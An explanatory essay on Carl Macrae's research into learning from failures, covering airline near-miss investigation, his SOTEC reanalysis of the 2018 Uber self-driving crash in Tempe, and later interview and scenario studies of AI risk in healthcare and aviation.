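# Carl Macrae on learning from the failures of autonomous systems, with aviation safety as the model

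## How airlines learn from near misses: the fieldwork behind Close Calls

Carl Macrae is an applied psychologist who studies how people in dangerous and heavily regulated industries learn when things go wrong. According to Clark, in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*, Macrae helped create England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, a national body for investigating failures in patient care, and is now a research professor at THIS Institute, a healthcare research centre in Cambridge. Before he wrote about AI, or about the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, he spent several years watching airline safety investigators at work. Much of what he later proposed builds on what he saw there.

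An accident is an event that causes serious harm or damage. An incident is a safety event that people are supposed to report, usually one in which nobody was seriously harmed. A near miss, or close call, is an incident that could have become an accident. Macrae's book *Close Calls* (2014) opens with a famous near miss. In November 1989 the crew of a Boeing 747 came out of thick cloud over Heathrow, seconds before touchdown, and found that they had drifted outside the airport fence. They aborted the landing and cleared a hotel by about twelve feet. Hardly any reports that reach an airline's safety office are like that, and a more typical one concerns a crew who entered the wrong departure route into the flight computer and corrected it after take-off.

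### Where the lessons come from

Accident investigation is aviation's oldest source of lessons. A state body, such as the Air Accidents Investigation Branch in Britain or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, examines the wreckage and recordings to work out what happened. Macrae (2014), in *The Invisible Work of Risk Management*, dates the first formal British inquiry to 1912. The drawback is that these lessons come only after an accident, as Mike O'Leary of British Airways remarked, with Macrae and Nick Pidgeon, in a paper for Johnson's *Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents (IRIA 2002)*.

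Airlines run incident reporting systems, through which staff report safety events for analysis. British Airways pilots had to report anything with possible safety implications, and they filed about 150 reports a week. Airlines also use flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flight data to find departures from set safety limits. The British Airways software looked for about sixty kinds of event. For instance, it flagged altitude deviations of more than 400 feet and gave larger deviations higher severity scores.

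A flight recorder can pick up an event that the crew never noticed, but it records the pilots' control inputs and not the decisions behind them. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite say this is why pilots should also file a written report. British Airways ran into the problem when it found that serious ground-proximity warnings were more frequent on its newer aircraft, which had electronic displays, than on its older ones. Recordings could not explain the difference, and pilots rarely wrote about losing track of their situation in reports that managers could read. In the airline's voluntary, confidential questionnaire on human factors, 60 per cent of the coded references to crews' awareness on the newer fleets were favourable, compared with 79 per cent on the older ones. The evidence is thin (396 coded references in some 3,700 reports), but this kind of evidence can come only from people who are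 willing to report it.

Witnesses are willing to speak candidly only if doing so will not ruin them. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international rulebook for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective of an inquiry and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings. The equivalent within a company is a just culture, meaning rules and norms that let people report errors without unfair blame or punishment. O'Leary, Macrae and Pidgeon reprint the British Airways version, which the chief executive signed. Except in cases of recklessness, the airline would not normally discipline employees over safety events they had reported. Employees who discovered an incident and did not report it faced the full disciplinary process. Flight data needed a further safeguard because pilots do not choose to submit it. If an event looked serious, a union representative talked to the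 crew, and managers received the crew's account without names.

### The fieldwork

Macrae's study began as doctoral research at the University of East Anglia. It was an ethnography, a long first-hand observation of people in their own setting. *Analyzing Near-Miss Events* (Macrae, 2007) gives the fullest account of the methods. He studied 26 investigators in five airlines and two national air safety agencies. Five of the seven organisations were in the UK and two in Australia. Ten of the investigators worked for one large airline, and most of the evidence comes from there.

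He started with interviews at that airline, including a round in which seven investigators each talked through a set of ten incidents. He then observed investigators for about 400 hours over three months, sitting beside them as they assessed 464 reports and asking them to explain their reasoning. Next he interviewed people at the other six organisations to see whether his findings applied there, and finally he took the findings back to the main airline for comment. *Interrogating the Unknown* (Macrae 2007) gives the total as 38 interviews over three years, but the rounds it lists add up to 39, and the book gives the period as four years.

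Of the five airlines where Macrae did his fieldwork, two were large, one was medium-sized and two were small, although Downer (2017), in a *Book Review* of *Close Calls*, describes them as "five large airlines". The smallest handled about 200 reports a year, while each of the large ones handled 8,000.

The investigators at the main airline were former pilots, engineers and cabin crew with between two and twenty years of experience in safety oversight. They worked in a unit outside the chain of command and had no authority to give orders. Four or five of them might deal with 9,000 reports a year, many only a line long.

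### What investigators mean by safe

Risks are usually rated by combining how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. British Airways had a three-by-three grid of severity against likelihood of recurrence, which gave five grades from A to E. Macrae found that investigators used such tools but were deeply sceptical of how much they helped in daily work.

The Concorde crash outside Paris in July 2000 shows why they were sceptical. The plane ran over a strip of metal on the runway, a tyre burst, debris from the tyre damaged the wing, a fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire. An investigator told Macrae that every one of those factors happens every day. If any small mishap can end in catastrophe when combined with certain others, then rating reports by their worst possible outcome puts them all in the top grade. Estimating likelihood hardly helps, since the probabilities are tiny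 and nobody knows them well.

So the investigators asked what had stopped an event from becoming a catastrophe, and what would have stopped it if that had failed too. They judged safety by the defences still in reserve. Macrae calls this working theory organisational risk resilience. Suppose a crew gets a genuine warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and pulls up. The alarm worked, the crew responded correctly, and nobody was hurt. Investigators still regarded such an event as about as serious as a near miss can be, because nothing else stood between the aircraft and the terrain. They considered a mid-air collision warning less serious if the crew had been expecting it and the controller had also spotted the conflict.

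In the book's chapter *Understanding and Interpreting Safety*, Macrae (2014) grants that an absence of harm can be a helpful indicator, but the investigators argued that it leaves too much out.

On this view, a defence includes both equipment and the practices that make it effective. A ground-proximity alarm protects nobody unless the crew have trained for it, someone has written a sound procedure, and someone else checks that crews follow it. Macrae (2014), in *Analysing and Assessing Risk*, describes safety as something people produce through defensive practices throughout the organisation. Investigators looked for six things when they assessed those practices, and Macrae gives a reported incident for each.

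| Attribute | What investigators wanted to know | A reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Do people have the skills, tools and conditions for the task? | A crew used a new automated system to calculate take-off speed, then set the flaps by old habit |
| Awareness | Do they understand what is happening? | Engineers blamed debris for an electrical smell; a later inspection found screws through the wiring |
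| Communication | Do they share information in time? | Two pilots flew an awkward go-around with different ideas of what they were doing |
| Verification | Can somebody check the work? | A pilot misplaced a speed marker on a dial that the other pilot could not easily read |
| Specification | Do procedures fit actual practice? | One engineer loosened every bolt, as the manual required; a colleague retightened only those that local custom would have touched |
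| Margin | Is anything left in reserve? | A crew dipped into emergency fuel while waiting for a snowstorm to pass |

An investigator could reach one of three broad verdicts from this: the defences were adequate for the time being, they had weakened, or they were so poor that a small failure could develop into a large one. The method is attractive because an investigator can learn from a single harmless event, but it depends heavily on that investigator's judgement.

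### From a report to an inquiry

Both 2007 papers describe the same engine warning. A crew broke off a take-off at low speed because an instrument indicated that a compressor fan in one engine was spinning too fast. They called the airline's engineering control centre, where staff advised them to run the engine twice with the aircraft stationary and to leave if the runs were clear. Both were, and the crew departed as planned.

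Investigators give most reports of rejected take-offs a quick look, since crews reject take-offs as a normal part of operations. This one held the investigator's attention because he "thought they would have done other checks before restarting", though he was not certain. Macrae found that investigators noticed risks in four ways: they saw a connection with a past accident, a pattern across several reports, a discrepancy between what happened and what should have happened, or something they had never met before. In this case, the investigator noticed a slight discrepancy.

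The incident did not matter in its outcome. It might still matter a good deal for what it showed about the defences, because the engineers' advice was itself a defence and other crews would be calling the same control centre.

Investigators usually then link the report to other events. No such link appears in the papers for the engine warning, but in other cases the link made a report seem important. When a crew used nearly the full length of a wet runway after a distraction over the windscreen wipers, the investigator at once called it "a bit of a QF1", after another airline's flight that had overrun a runway in heavy rain. Another investigator linked four reports that had little in common on the surface but all seemed to involve distraction: a slow response to the autothrottle, a small roll over a stop line, a forgotten altimeter setting and a manoeuvre flown too slowly. Reports of loose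 cargo rose from three in one month to about seven in the next, and investigators traced them all to one terminal. Investigators could call as few as two events a "trend", and they admitted that some of their links were tenuous, but they preferred a false alarm to a late one. Macrae does not count how many of these hunches came to nothing, so it is unclear how much effort went into false alarms.

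*Interrogating the Unknown* mainly found that the investigators looked for ignorance, including their own, and treated a gap in what people knew about the operation as a sign that there might be a risk. They had learned to do this from experience. Contractors, such as the firm supplying the de-icing fluid, changed without anyone mentioning it. A quiet week suggested that staff had stopped reporting. One report of a fire warning in a cargo bay turned out to concern heat outside the bay, where the fireproofing and the extinguishers were of no use. To one investigator, being taken by surprise meant having been "derelict". Macrae (2014), in *Identifying and Constructing Risks*, explains that this early stage matters so much because nobody can analyse or address a threat that nobody has identified. In the engine case, the question was whether the people in engineering control knew which checks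 the warning called for.

To find out, the investigator made some telephone calls. The two papers differ on what he learned. In the earlier one, the airline's engine specialists "weren't happy" and believed that further checks may have been appropriate. In the later one, they confirmed that the warning belonged to a class that required extra maintenance checks before departure. It is therefore unclear whether a required check was missed or there was only a shared concern that more checks might have been needed. Either way, the inquiry moved on from the engine to engineering control's advice and procedures.

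Investigators had no power to give orders, so they put questions to specialists, sent weekly briefings to directors and prepared papers for the board. In his 2014 article, Macrae describes them as spreading their doubts around the company until the people responsible looked into the matter. They chose which problems to pursue by weighing how much there was to learn, whether somebody was already dealing with the problem, and whether anything practical could be done. For example, after a pilot's seat lurched forward during a landing, engineers replaced the slightly worn rails and referred the matter to the manufacturer. The investigators decided they had nothing to add for the moment.

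The last step is to check whether anything improved. Neither paper describes this step for the engine warning, but another case shows how it worked. Ground staff at one airport kept guiding aircraft too close to a building, and once an engine struck a concrete pillar. The station's managers had a plan, and the investigators left them to it. When more reports came in several weeks later, the investigators concluded that the plan had failed and stepped in themselves. Watching for repeat events is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it works only while people keep reporting.

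A harder problem with influence that rests on questions alone is that managers have to answer them. In the *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), edited by Downer and Power, Andrew Hopkins describes a place where they did not. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The tower involved had released vapour clouds six times in the previous ten years. Staff investigated every release but never questioned the basic design or the way of operating that kept producing them. The site's process safety manager understood what close calls meant but had little standing with senior managers, who were under pressure to cut costs. Hopkins counts the weak position of safety specialists among the causes of the disaster. Macrae's investigators had no executive authority either, but their method seems to have worked because the airline took their questions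 seriously. An industry that copied the reporting system would also need its managers to respond this way, which is harder to achieve.

### Why near misses matter more as accidents become rare

In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents in commercial aviation, about one for every million miles flown. Downer calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. But 2016 was the sixth year in a row in which scheduled airlines in the United States flew without a death. Investigators used to draw their lessons from accidents. Past a certain level of safety there are too few accidents to learn from, so investigators have to study near misses instead.

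Near misses are an imperfect source of evidence because some go unnoticed. The danger of the 747 over the hotel was obvious even to non-experts. But a controller who almost confuses two call signs may come close to causing a collision without ever realising it, leaving no trace to study. Downer borrows Macrae's phrase to describe near misses as a "less pure seam" than the one accident investigators work.

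As reporting grows, the reports become even harder to interpret. In his essay for the 2010 special issue, Macrae describes how near misses used to be close to a crash but are now often close to a limit set in advance. One crew landed with slightly more than the required emergency fuel after a long hold and a snowstorm. The airline's risk managers worried because the aircraft had come close to the reserve, although it was some way from running out of fuel. Macrae suggests calling such events "distant-misses". As the system becomes more cautious, its reports begin earlier in the chain of causes, and it is harder to tell from any one of them whether an accident was ever likely.

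### What the fieldwork leaves unmeasured

In *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, Macrae writes that his concepts capture the ideals of the investigators' practice, and he does not claim that the investigators lived up to these ideals. He says that whether the findings carry over to other industries is an empirical question. All seven organisations ran well-established reporting programmes, so the study cannot compare them with a struggling airline or separate the effect of good investigators from that of good aircraft, training and regulation. Macrae regularly took his findings back to the investigators, which was a fair test of whether he had described their thinking correctly, but not of whether their thinking was correct. He was right to disguise technical details to protect the people involved, but this means that outsiders cannot check the incidents against other records.

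The study shows well how skilled people in a mature industry interpret reports that give little detail. It doesn't show how many accidents they prevent, and the nearest thing to evidence on that comes from British Airways. O'Leary and his co-authors conclude that the airline's risk management reduced the number of dangerous events. In 1994 its staff filed 4,613 safety reports, of which investigators rated 123 as high risk. In 2001 they filed 9,345, of which only 19 got that rating, although the number of flights had barely changed.

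That may well be right, since a working system should produce more reports but fewer alarming ones. But the ratings came from the airline's own safety department, using a scheme it had standardised only in 1994, and by the paper's own account practitioners relied on instinct rather than calculation at the highest level. One of Macrae's investigators told him that last year's score and this year's need not agree, "because your knowledge has moved". Some of the fall could therefore come from changes in how reports were scored. The paper does not compare the airline with another, and fatal accidents at a single carrier are too rare to settle the question.

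## One accident reanalysed: the 2018 Uber crash and five sources of risk

Airlines had thousands of reports to learn from and very few accidents. For self-driving cars, Macrae studied a single accident that federal investigators and journalists had documented in unusual detail. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

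In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) uses the crash to build a general account of how autonomous and intelligent systems (AIS) fail. AIS are technologies that reason and act towards a goal without real-time human input. Macrae argues that their risks are sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

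### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach to the collision from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software registered and did |
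|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance by laser, detects an unknown object ("other"), treated as static |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, at first static, then expected to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
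| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

The software detected Herzberg for more than five seconds without determining that she was crossing. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It was also not designed to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could have predicted such a path from her movement alone, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

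Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression", and the software didn't warn the operator when it began. The car was already slowing for a planned turn, so its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second, and it travelled about 19 metres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its limits, not merely to make the impact less severe.

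Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This fear was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended Uber's, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking was the cause.

The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than it seems to. When the software recognised the emergency, avoiding Herzberg already required more braking than its limits allowed. The brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit her. The software missed its best chance to avoid her in the four seconds before it recognised the emergency.

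### The defences that were missing

The airline investigators Macrae studied judged an event by what else could have stopped it. In Tempe, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done so, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber found a way to run both systems together.

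The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her last long glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to record unusual events. Uber then merged the two jobs. A camera faced the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber also had no safety management system, meaning a formal, company-wide way of finding and controlling risks. The head of operations served as safety manager too, with no experience in safety management.

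### From 48 documents to 24 patterns

Macrae collected 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber (including an outside review it had commissioned) and 23 press reports. Using a method called constant comparison, he labelled everything relevant in each document, merged the labels into broader concepts, and revised these against the documents until they accounted for the failures. He then compared the concepts with existing theories of accidents.

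Macrae identified five domains of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. Their initials give the framework its name, SOTEC. Each domain contains several patterns of risk, or recurring kinds of failure.

| Domain | Pattern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Disruption amplifiers | Features of the system make a small disruption grow into a critical one |
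| | Failure cascades | One failure sets off the next, with little chance to step in |
| | Vigilance dependencies | Safety relies on a person watching the automation at every moment |
| | Test permeabilities | New versions reach public settings with few safety checks |
| Organisational | Invisible automation | People cannot tell what the automation is doing |
| | Governance gaps | The organisation lacks ways to set safety standards, monitor them and act on shortcomings |
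| | Regulatory voids | Regulators set no safety requirements and do not oversee the technology |
| | Supervisory degradation | The organisation gives too little support to those who supervise the automation |
| | Competency limits | Nobody has the role or expertise to manage some part of safety |
| Technological | Automation immaturity | The system regularly meets situations beyond its abilities |
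| | Capability constraints | Designers restrict a safety function to improve performance or comfort |
| | Hazard masking | Technical processes hide a hazard or make it ambiguous |
| | Sensitivity smoothing | The system damps its warnings or responses in order to behave more smoothly |
| | Autonomy reliance | The system has no simpler technical backup |
| Epistemic | Learning lag | Operations produce surprises faster than staff can analyse them |
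| | Operational disengagement | Developers make little use of operators' experience |
| | Insensitivity to experience | The organisation misses the safety lessons of events it has already met |
| | Simulatory inattention | Developers neglect simulation |
| | Competitive secrecy | Fear of exposing secrets or weaknesses discourages people from sharing safety data |
| Cultural | Performative production | Staff chase a public metric that is a poor guide to quality or safety |
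| | Existential pressure | Fear for the organisation's survival leads to overambitious targets |
| | Concern quashing | Staff lack the power or the confidence to raise safety concerns |
| | Developmental disintegration | Fast, scattered development takes priority over integrated safety oversight |
| | Presumptive reliability | People assume that a human monitor will stay vigilant for long periods |

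Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on one another. The category draws on the theory of Charles Perrow, who argued that catastrophic accidents may be "normal" in systems whose parts interact unpredictably (complexity) and depend heavily on each other (tight coupling), because a small failure can spread before anyone can stop it. In the Uber crash, one failure clearly led to another. The software misclassified Herzberg and so did not predict her path correctly. It therefore took no early action, and by the time it detected an emergency, its own limits ruled out hard braking.

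Macrae draws on James Reason to explain organisational risks, which arise from the way people arrange, support and supervise work. Reason treated safety as a series of imperfect defences and accidents as the result of several weaknesses coinciding. In the pattern of invisible automation, one defence failed to support another. Uber relied on the operator in an emergency, but its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

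Technological risks lie in what a machine can and cannot do. Macrae draws here on Nancy Leveson, who explains accidents as failures of control, in which designers build in mistaken assumptions or a system moves outside safe limits and nobody corrects it. One such risk is hazard masking, which occurred when the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history and so treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of unrelated objects.

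Epistemic risks come from gaps and errors in what people know about a system, an idea Macrae takes from Downer's work on the limits of engineering knowledge. The evidence for insensitivity to experience is strong. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to expect this but did not prepare the software for it. Learning lag is closer to Macrae's airline research, but the evidence for it comes from a single press report. According to that report, several days passed before anyone reviewed some serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. The report also quotes a manager who advised Uber, days before the crash, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

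The cultural domain covers shared values, beliefs and habits. Barry Turner showed how organisations come to misread or ignore warnings, and Diane Vaughan showed how they gradually accept departures from their own standards. As an example of what he calls concern quashing, Macrae reports that Uber's staff had no authority to halt testing and, before the crash, no channel for reporting concerns without fear of punishment. The NTSB adds that Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues. But Uber's rules prescribed dismissal for using a phone while driving, a policy very different from the just culture that British Airways had promised its crews.

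### From miles and comfort to the missing brakes

Macrae also describes how patterns in different domains reinforced one another. In 2016 Uber's chief executive said that unless the company was among the first to market with self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". By early 2018 the self-driving unit was reportedly aiming to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of the year, while a new chief executive considered closing it. These circumstances created existential pressure. The industry and the press measured progress in miles driven autonomously, which encouraged performative production.

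From there, Macrae traces two effects. He links the desire for more test miles to the cut from two operators to one, a case of supervisory degradation. He links the desire for a comfortable ride to action suppression, a case of sensitivity smoothing. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. The two effects combined in the last seconds before the crash, when the software delayed action and relied on a lone operator who was looking at her phone.

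Uber's statements to the NTSB only partly support this chain. The company said that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars, which fits the desire to log more miles. It also said that a new tablet had made the recording task simple enough for one person. It discussed braking in terms of false alarms and unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Both comfort and safety can be reasons to avoid these, so the design alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more. The link between the braking design and the comfort target comes from press reports, and Macrae says only that the two were "reportedly associated".

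### Cause, blame and the operator's conviction

Unlike Macrae, the NTSB ranked the causes. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

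The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasised safety culture. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as calling the failings of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". This is much closer to Macrae's reading.

The criminal case dealt only with the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. According to BusinessLIVE (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023 and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

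*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anybody in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded in an instant. She would not have needed to if she had been watching the road, because the NTSB estimated that she would have had at least two seconds. Vasquez neglected her job of monitoring the car, but Uber had made that job its last defence, and the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

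### What one crash can support

Macrae already knew the outcome when he began his analysis, as did nearly everyone whose account he used. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place", which is easier to say afterwards. Many of the same weaknesses were presumably present on earlier runs of the route that ended without harm, and Macrae does not compare Uber with a developer that had no fatal crash. His analysis can therefore show that a pattern was present, but not how much it contributed to the crash.

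The 24 patterns also overlap. Macrae uses action suppression as evidence for disruption amplifiers, failure cascades, invisible automation and sensitivity smoothing. In places he describes action suppression too broadly, as a delay in responding to any perceived hazard. The NTSB's data show that it applied only to emergencies and that, 0.3 seconds before it began, the software had planned to steer around Herzberg without delay.

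Macrae's evidence for the organisational domain comes mostly from the NTSB, but his evidence for the epistemic and cultural domains relies heavily on press reports, which often cite unnamed insiders. Two reporters, Bort of Insider and Efrati of The Information, wrote 11 of the 23 reports. Macrae considers the reporting well sourced, and some of it disclosed internal emails and data. Still, his evidence is hardest to check on commercial pressure and the silencing of concerns, where he goes furthest beyond the NTSB.

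The evidence is inconsistent about how often Uber's software failed. According to one press report, Uber's cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, which Macrae cites as a sign of immature automation. But the NTSB attributes the operator's inattention to complacency, which research associates with machines that rarely fail, and on the night of the crash the car had gone 19 minutes since its last handover. The right remedy depends on the failure rate, because software that fails constantly should not be on public roads, but if failures are rare, it needs a better safeguard than one person's attention.

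Other methods answer narrower questions more precisely. Volvo used simulations to estimate the effect of leaving its braking system on. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Nobody can rerun the crash with a different company culture, so this kind of test favours technical explanations. Macrae also cites work on the crash by Stanton, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2019) to support methods that examine a whole sociotechnical system. He does not compare SOTEC's results with those of an established method, which would have shown whether his five domains identify anything that the established method misses.

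None of the 24 patterns covers road design, although the median beside the crash site had a decorative brick layout that looked like a footpath. The city replaced it with rocks afterwards. The omission is understandable in a framework about autonomous systems, but it means that SOTEC is not a complete account even of the crash it came from. Macrae calls the framework provisional, an early step in theorising, and leaves the question of how well it explains failures elsewhere to further research.

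## Interviews and scenarios: does the framework hold outside the crash?

Macrae built SOTEC from one crash but meant it to cover autonomous and intelligent systems in general, including those in hospitals and financial markets. Near the end of his 2022 paper, he gives brief examples of other failures that SOTEC might help explain. Since then he has interviewed people who work on AI in healthcare and started to plan for a failure that has not happened. Other researchers have tried the framework on aviation and on a swarm of small robots.

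### Failures that seem to fit

One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another so fast that they caused a trillion-dollar fall in the US stock market that lasted 36 minutes. Macrae suggests that disruption amplifiers and failure cascades may explain it. Another example is the fatal crash in 2016 of a Tesla Model S, which drove under the side of a lorry while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2019 a Model 3 crashed in almost exactly the same way. Macrae sees this as a possible case of insensitivity to experience.

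The most instructive example is a model that advised on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned from past cases and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the rest, when in fact they are at higher risk. Asthmatic patients in the records had done better, but only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had followed the model's advice, they might have sent such patients home without the intensive care that had made them appear low-risk.

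Macrae classes this as hazard masking and automation immaturity, both technological patterns. That is reasonable, but the failure could also count as organisational, because a local admissions practice shaped the data, or as epistemic, because only somebody who knew about that practice could make sense of the result.

None of these examples tests the framework. Macrae picked them after he had built it, and he names one or two matching patterns for each. He does not look for failures that match none of the 24 patterns. Two similar crashes are also not enough to show that Tesla was insensitive to experience. One would have to know what its engineers concluded after 2016 and what they changed. Macrae is careful to say only that SOTEC "may" apply.

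### Asking people who work with AI

For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (published online in January 2024 and in print in 2025), Macrae interviewed 40 people who develop, manage or regulate AI in healthcare, where a typical use is reading medical images for signs of disease. He analysed the interviews using template analysis, in which a researcher starts with provisional categories and revises them while applying them to the transcripts. His starting categories came from SOTEC.

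The main change from the 2022 version is that the framework now covers resilience as well as risk. The Uber crash was a poor place to look for resilience because the defences had failed. People describing their everyday work can also say what keeps it safe, and Macrae identifies patterns of resilience that may counter the risks. He thus returns to the airline investigators' approach of judging safety by the defences still in reserve. Ansell, in *The AI Two-Step*, quotes the practical conclusion that regulators should "actively build 'positive' capabilities for resilience and safety" as well as reduce risks.

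*Systemic AI Safety* (Macrae, 2026), a set of questions healthcare organisations can use to assess themselves, goes further and defines all five domains as kinds of capability. One question is how staff and patients will get support to report concerns about AI, which is roughly the opposite of the quashing of concerns Macrae found at Uber. Hospital managers will probably find this version more useful, since they can use it to decide what to build. It is also harder to prove wrong, because if a domain can contain both strengths and weaknesses, an analyst will find something to put in it at any organisation.

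Forty interviews provide a much broader base of evidence than one accident, and they can cover ordinary work that no accident inquiry would document. But they record what people believe about risk, so they cannot show how often a given weakness leads to harm or whether a given form of resilience prevents it.

The same limit applies in aviation. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety, AI or both. The experts had worked in aviation for 22 years on average, and eight were in Europe. They were mostly forecasting, because European and American regulators currently keep AI out of safety-critical systems and ban machine learning during flight. The researchers coded the answers descriptively before sorting them into the five SOTEC domains, and identified eleven risks.

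| Domain | Risks the experts raised |
|---|---|
| Structural | Technology changes faster than safety checks can follow |
| Organisational | Unclear responsibility for bad decisions; changing jobs for pilots and controllers |
| Technological | Difficulty of certifying AI; confusion about how human it is |
| Epistemic | Too little data on rare emergencies; AI specialists who are new to aviation; loss of hands-on knowledge; difficulty of tracing why an AI system failed |
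| Cultural | Plans that overlook how people really work; faith in predicting every hazard in advance |

Certification is one of the harder problems. An inspector who approves a component today expects it to be the same in ten years, but a system that keeps learning may have changed within five. Some of the experts thought engineers could keep the system's outputs within set limits and certify those. One doubted that it made sense to certify in advance something designed to change. The experts also disagreed about responsibility. One would hold the designer of the AI component responsible, while another wanted the pilot or controller to stay in charge.

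The most useful finding may be one expert's account of how pilots use uncertified equipment that airlines already have. Pilots are not meant to use it as a primary source of information, but the expert said they do because it is more appealing than the certified systems. If that is right, keeping AI out of safety-critical systems protects passengers less than it seems to, since crews can make a system critical by relying on it.

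Many of the eleven risks were already on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's list of AI challenges. Most of the others were things that certification tends to miss, such as unofficial working practices and attitudes to the pace of change. Hayes and Skogstad attribute these additions to the SOTEC perspective combined with the experts' views. But the experts had raised these points before anyone sorted their answers, so open interviews might have produced the same list without the framework.

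The sorting of risks into categories was also debatable. One expert feared that regulators would not have time to assess one version of a product before the next arrived. Hayes and Skogstad treat this as a structural risk, but it closely resembles learning lag, which Macrae classes as epistemic. Experts can also be mistaken about the technology. One said that machine learning turns everything into general rules and does not remember special cases. This is too sweeping, because large neural networks can memorise individual training examples. Hayes and Skogstad acknowledge that ten people are too few to compare views between specialisms or countries.

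### Imagining a failure before it happens

Macrae also planned to rehearse the response to an invented failure. According to Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents*, the project was to run in 2023 and 2024 in partnership with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care services in England.

The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* sets out a four-stage plan. The team would first devise a scenario of major failure, such as an AI system missing a diagnosis in many patients' scans. They would then work out which smaller incidents might come before it and what data each organisation would need. Next, they would simulate an investigation from start to finish, and finally they would use the results to define the roles and institutions that the health service lacks.

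The University of York reports results from the early part of this plan. The team explored possible incidents and their precursors in a range of care settings, then concentrated on imaging and diagnosis, with regulators and clinicians helping to analyse the risks. It was still developing the detailed scenario and had not yet run the simulated investigation. Such a rehearsal could show, for instance, that nobody holds the records an investigator would need. Until it takes place, the project shows how Macrae would prepare for an AI failure but provides little evidence about whether the preparation works.

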